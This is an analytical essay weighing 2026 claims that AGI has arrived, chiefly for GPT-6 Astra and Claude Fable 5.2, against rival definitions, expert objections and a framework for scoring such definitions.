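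Two veterans of AGI research told Musser that today's systems fall short in other ways. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason much better. No human meets that standard either. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, says it only does faster what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark.

### Huang's two declarations

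Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said twice in 2026 that AGI has arrived. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it already existed. His working definition, which R&D World describes as modest, required an AI agent to create an app that is briefly popular and worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

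The definition requires only one success, but is otherwise not modest, because hardly anyone could create a billion-dollar app. As with Suleyman's test, that success might come from luck, and it would be weak evidence that the agent could do other kinds of work. Huang's concession that even more agents than Nvidia has employees couldn't build the company is more revealing. Nvidia's employees, who number fewer than 100,000, did build it. If he is right, the agents presumably lack something that those employees have between them.

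Huang's second declaration, in September, did not define AGI. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reprints his post on X, in which he congratulated OpenAI and said that 400,000 more GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, were coming online. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs.

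TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* points out that Huang had recently called the term AGI effectively meaningless, and treats his post partly as an advertisement. Nvidia gains from excitement about AI. UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI* gives Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue as $96 billion, including $89 billion from its data-centre business. Huang's claim could still be true, but he gives readers nothing to check, so they have little reason to rely on his word.

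### Whether OpenAI declared AGI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came closest to defining AGI earlier in the year, when he said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether it had arrived. R&D World quotes him as expecting an AGI within a couple of years that would still be jagged but could do almost any intellectual task people use a computer for.

By September, Greg Brockman was calling AGI a "blurry thing". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before Astra's launch, he said OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

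At the press briefing on 3 September, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI itself made the claim. Fried's headline attributes the welcome to OpenAI, and Musser writes that OpenAI says AGI may have arrived or may be imminent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* attributes the belief to Brockman alone.

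OpenAI doesn't appear to have formally declared AGI, although its president, Brockman, gave a personal opinion at a company event that is easy to mistake for a declaration. The best evidence is his answer to a reporter who asked whether the company was making one. He didn't say yes, but said the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes this account from The New Stack, a technology news site. The opening of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the most intelligent in the world and lists its scores, but doesn't call it an AGI.

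Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been less attached to the term "AGI". He recently called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists* reports that in November he described AI as "mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists and able to do "a lot of parts" of white-collar jobs. Taken literally, the remark about scientists comes close to OpenAI's looser definition of AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans", but the remark about jobs falls well short of the definition in its Charter. In early December, he predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). The reports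 of the November and December talks don't mention any declaration that AGI had arrived.

Astra probably doesn't meet even Brockman's own earlier description. AGI Society lists Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, as 72.6%. A system that fails more than a quarter of the test's tasks can't do almost all computer work, unless the test is much harder than ordinary computer work.

### Replies to the September claims

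AGI Society published its comparison a week after Astra's launch. It noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so it compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It found evidence on several aspects of general intelligence, but nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others. For the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain through its design, AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. Because of these gaps and its reliance on other systems, the comparison can't establish whether Astra is an AGI.

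The comparison also quotes Brockman as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" and attributes the quote to the Stratechery interview. The published transcript doesn't contain the sentence, though Fried reports that Brockman gave the same opinion at the briefing.

Gary Marcus replied that such a big claim needs a clear definition and convincing evidence, according to UNIAN. He referred to the ten tasks he had agreed with Miles Brundage, which is fair because he had committed to them in advance. His older examples are weaker. In an October 2025 lecture, according to R&D World, he mentioned models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant or drew five hands when asked for three. Those failures are no evidence about a model released almost a year later. His general argument, that language models often fail outside what their developers trained them on, is still worth testing, though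 Astra's results on unfamiliar games count against it to some extent.

Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but "all" is a stricter standard than most definitions use. A few odd failures would matter for Legg's minimal AGI, which requires that a long search find no such failures, but they would hardly matter for a definition based on "most" tasks.

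Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI because there is no stable definition or measure to judge it by. But without one, nobody can say that Astra isn't AGI either. She is right on the narrower point that a high score shows that a system does well on that benchmark, but can't by itself show that the system belongs to a different category of intelligence.

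Cotra had a similar argument at the start of the year, when the writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. She disagreed because people could do useful mental work that the model couldn't, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She didn't think better software around the model would fix this, because AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. Her example predates Astra, but the abilities she named are still among the least tested.

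### Claude Fable 5.2 and "jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick reached a more favourable verdict in November about a different system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing he stated his definition first, asking for a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". Besides reprogramming a small keyboard, he gave it these tasks:

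| Task | What Fable did | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Make a video to impress his readers | Produced it in code from one prompt, at what he considers an expert's level | He mentions no failure |
| Start a business earning $20,000 a year, with 20 minutes a month of his time | Screened 22 ideas and read agendas from 201 local governments to find upcoming projects for equipment sellers | Relied on infrastructure that didn't exist yet; he stopped it before launch |
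| Recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 | Built a website covering 35 works, with notes from Auden's own writing | The first version was joyless and the second childish; some readings ignored Auden's views |
| Do original research on entrepreneurship | Estimated that cutting Colorado's company filing fee from $50 to $1 raised registrations by about 17% | Didn't preregister the study as asked, and wrote 182 pages |

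Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the business plan at the end of a semester. Fable's own guess at the business's chance of success was 20–40%. Mollick thinks he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week, far more than the 20 minutes a month he had asked for.

Fable fixed each problem with the literature course within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but found none of them on its own. Burnell and colleagues would count this as a weakness in metacognition. It also limits Fable's autonomy, because someone who knew less about poetry might have published the first version. The research paper grew so long for a related reason. Fable added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

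Mollick's definition requires an AI to do only most tasks, so being completely unable to do a few wouldn't disqualify Fable. He stops short of calling it AGI because of gaps *within* many tasks. An employer would have the same problem with a worker who did nine-tenths of every assignment superbly but couldn't tell which tenth was missing.

One expert's impressions are limited evidence. Mollick chose the tasks, knew which system had done them, and was often the only human judge. He says nobody has fully checked the research results. But he tested Fable on long, open-ended work that benchmarks tend to avoid, and readers can look at much of what it made.

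### GPT-6 Astra against the main definitions

In the table, "not tested" means that there doesn't appear to be a published result that would settle the question.

| Definition or standard | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: open-ended range, at any level | Met | Models of 2023 already qualified |
| "Emerging AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Met | ChatGPT reached this level in 2023 |
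| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Not tested | No published rating across most cognitive tasks |
| *A Definition of AGI*: 100% in ten domains | Not tested | In August the official scores stopped at GPT-5's 57% |
| ARC Prize: learn any human skill as efficiently as people | Not tested | Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's games in few moves, but these are a small sample of human skills |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperform people at most valuable work | Not tested | No result on a broad sample of complete jobs |
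| Forecasting Research Institute: beat 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | Not tested | No comparison across the occupations it covers |
| High-level machine intelligence: every task, better and more cheaply | Not met | Astra fails many computer tasks, and the definition also covers manual ones |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Not tested | No published run of *Montezuma's Revenge* or suitable Turing test |
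| Metaculus, first general AI system | Not tested | No two-hour Turing test or model car |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Not tested | No months-long search for failures; Legg called the claim premature in September |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Not met | All AI systems together have managed about seven, on a generous count |
| Buterin: carry on civilisation without people | Not met | Robots still struggle with housework, and people maintain the power stations |
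| Huang, March: an app briefly worth a billion dollars | Not tested | No report that Astra has made one |

Astra clearly meets only the definitions that require breadth but not much skill. It clearly fails those that require success at every task, success at a near-complete set of very hard tasks, or independence from human labour. The definitions in between are closer to what most researchers mean, but there isn't enough evidence about Astra itself to tell whether it meets them.

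The lack of a test result is no evidence that Astra probably meets the criterion. In July the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 16.1% of its freelance projects, and Astra would need to more than triple that rate to complete half of them. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI also left one of its own benchmarks of economic work out of the launch. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason, but a result on that benchmark would have been more relevant to the Charter than another mathematics score.

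Memory is especially hard to judge. Brockman told Stratechery that letting a model keep written notes goes "unreasonably far", and he regards whether memory sits inside the model as a detail. *A Definition of AGI* gives little credit for such workarounds, so people might still disagree about Astra's memory even after a thorough test.

### A destination with a blurred edge

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that a concept can be vague near its border and clear everywhere else, and he compares reaching AGI with driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving Chicago doesn't need to know whether Santa Cruz belongs to the Bay Area, and nobody would say she had arrived while she was still in Nebraska. Similarly, people could see without an exact definition that Deep Blue wasn't an AGI, and they would agree that a system able to do every job better than people was one.

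This comparison is a good answer to the objection that a term is meaningless without a sharp boundary. "Adult" and "city" have borderline cases, yet people use the words without much trouble. It also helps explain why the arguments have become more heated, since differences between definitions hardly mattered when every system was far from meeting any of them.

Agüera y Arcas and Buterin mean different things by AGI. Agüera y Arcas would accept a model that can attempt almost anything one asks in words, while Buterin wants robots that could keep civilisation going on their own. The term is therefore ambiguous as well as vague, and drawing a more precise boundary won't settle whether AGI has arrived while people use the word for different things.

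Jaggedness also makes it hard to measure a model's distance from AGI with a single number. Astra may be well past the threshold in mathematics but some way short of it in memory or judgement, and it may be impossible to say whether a model with the opposite strengths would be closer.

Irving's side has a good reply to both difficulties. If systems keep improving in their weak areas, one may eventually meet every definition that people care about, and the dispute will then be of little interest. That seems right, and the idea of a blurred edge does let us say that early systems are not yet AGI and that some future system clearly is. But it can't settle a case like Astra, which meets some definitions and fails others.

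### Whether arrival would have sudden effects

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, whose first test was an unmistakable event with immediate consequences for military power. AI affects the economy only as companies build products with it, reorganise their work and change their habits, a process that took decades with earlier technologies. On this view, the day a system becomes an AGI has little practical importance, and people may recognise it only in hindsight.

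Their view fits the months after September fairly well. Brockman announced a new era, and two months later Altman was still describing AI that could do parts of white-collar jobs. But two months is far too short to test a claim about decades.

Gradual progress can produce a sudden change in a job. Suppose a job has 20 steps and an error at any step ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job correctly on 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds on 82%. An employer might therefore go from ignoring AI to relying on it within one or two model releases.

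Brockman described a case of this kind earlier in the year. According to R&D World, one of his engineers couldn't get AI to do low-level systems work. The engineer later gave a newer version a design document, and the model built, measured and improved the whole thing. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept such cases without giving up their main point. Different jobs would reach the turning point in different years, so the economy as a whole might still change smoothly.

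Capabilities that need very few users are a more serious problem for them. Fried reports that Astra is the first model to reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's cybersecurity framework, which means it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. One attacker with such a model could do a great deal of damage even if no business had adopted it.

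AI research may be another exception, since Cotra expects AI companies to automate their own work quickly. If AI could do all of their research, they might start using it for that within months, regardless of how quickly hospitals and law firms adopted it.

Both cases could involve a threshold with rapid effects, but that threshold would be in hacking or AI research. A system could cross either one and still be unable to remember a conversation or run a shop. The examples therefore support watching specific capabilities rather than waiting for a general one. They are stronger evidence against the claim that no threshold matters than against the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, "AGI is not a milestone."

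### Giving up AGI as a goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), objecting to AGI as the guiding aim of research whether or not anyone is close to it. They argue that the word falsely suggests that researchers agree about what they want, makes poor science more likely, presents choices about values as purely technical, and excludes most of the people affected from those choices. The paper recommends more specific and more varied goals, with more people involved in setting them.

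Johnson, for example, told Information Age that the Charter's phrase "economically valuable" is itself a value judgement, which puts productivity ahead of things like care and ethical judgement. Marcus concludes that "maybe we don't need AGI right now." His example of an alternative is AlphaFold 3, a system many biologists use that only predicts the structures of molecules.

The best reply is that aiming for generality has worked. Researchers spent decades building separate systems for separate tasks, and language models now do many of those tasks without being rebuilt for each one. Brockman says that speech, images and text can all come from roughly one model with small adjustments. According to R&D World, OpenAI pulled back from its video generator, Sora, partly because Sora depended on a separate line of technology. A loose goal can also help a neglected field survive. Goertzel recalls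 that in the 1990s people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines, and the ambition helped a small community persist.

Both sides can be right, because the goal "build something general" may inspire productive research without helping outsiders judge whether the researchers have succeeded. Specific goals also involve value judgements, such as which disease to study first, but these are easier to identify and debate.

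It is more worrying when a company stops taking the term "AGI" seriously but leaves its promises about AGI in place. OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. If AGI is a "spiritual concept", nobody can tell when that promise applies. A company that drops the term should restate such commitments so that outsiders can check when they apply.

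Cotra's approach avoids this problem. She tries not to use "AGI", which she thinks "practically begs to be watered down", and offers self-sufficient AI instead. She also says that phrases in the old wording, such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all", are so bland that two people can interpret them in completely different ways without noticing.

### Scoring the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, keeps the rival definitions and scores how well each could settle a public claim. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses five criteria:

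- **Testability:** competent people could agree on whether a system has passed.
- **Generality:** the definition requires breadth, and a claimant can't choose the tasks after seeing the results.
- **Autonomy:** it states whether a system must act on its own, whatever the answer is.
- **Comparison:** it specifies the people or other standard that the system has to match.
- **Stability:** the rule keeps the same meaning over time.

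Each criterion gets a mark of low, partial or high, and there is no total:

| Type of definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Does most valuable work (Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
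| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who would gain from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. It is meant to expose conflicts of interest without treating them as proof that anyone is wrong.

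Aguilera Briones applies the framework to a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that only the loosest type of definition could support it. *A Definition of AGI* and Chollet's approach did not support it, Levels of AGI rated the systems "Emerging", and the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing labour on a large scale. The claim requires a system to beat the adult only at tasks the claimant has picked, while *A Definition of AGI* uses the same adult but requires success across the whole range of cognitive tasks.

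A defender of the claim could reply that the demanding definitions set the bar in the wrong place. If a system already does most of what an educated adult gets paid for, puzzles and memory tests may seem irrelevant. The paper accepts this argument as legitimate, but says it is about which definition to use, and that people should make it openly before they announce a result.

The scores should be treated with caution because one person chose the definitions, set the criteria and did the scoring. The paper acknowledges that independent scorers still need to try the method. The scores also depend on what the definition is for. Someone who wants an early warning of danger may prefer a vague definition that raises false alarms to a precise one that raises the alarm too late.

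Given Astra's results, "partial" would be a fairer mark than "high" for the testability of Chollet's approach. It got "high" because it has a concrete benchmark, but ARC Prize still declines to call Astra an AGI after its near-perfect score in one harness, so the benchmark alone evidently can't settle the question. "Partial" may also be fairer for other definitions that seem precise only because someone has attached a test to them.

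The September claims would score badly on any version of the framework because Huang and Brockman offered nothing that could be assessed. An auditor can still record that Huang sells the chips and Brockman was launching the product. Mollick's verdict on Fable would score better, because he stated his definition, listed what it left out, and described failures as well as successes. It would score higher still if someone else had judged the results.
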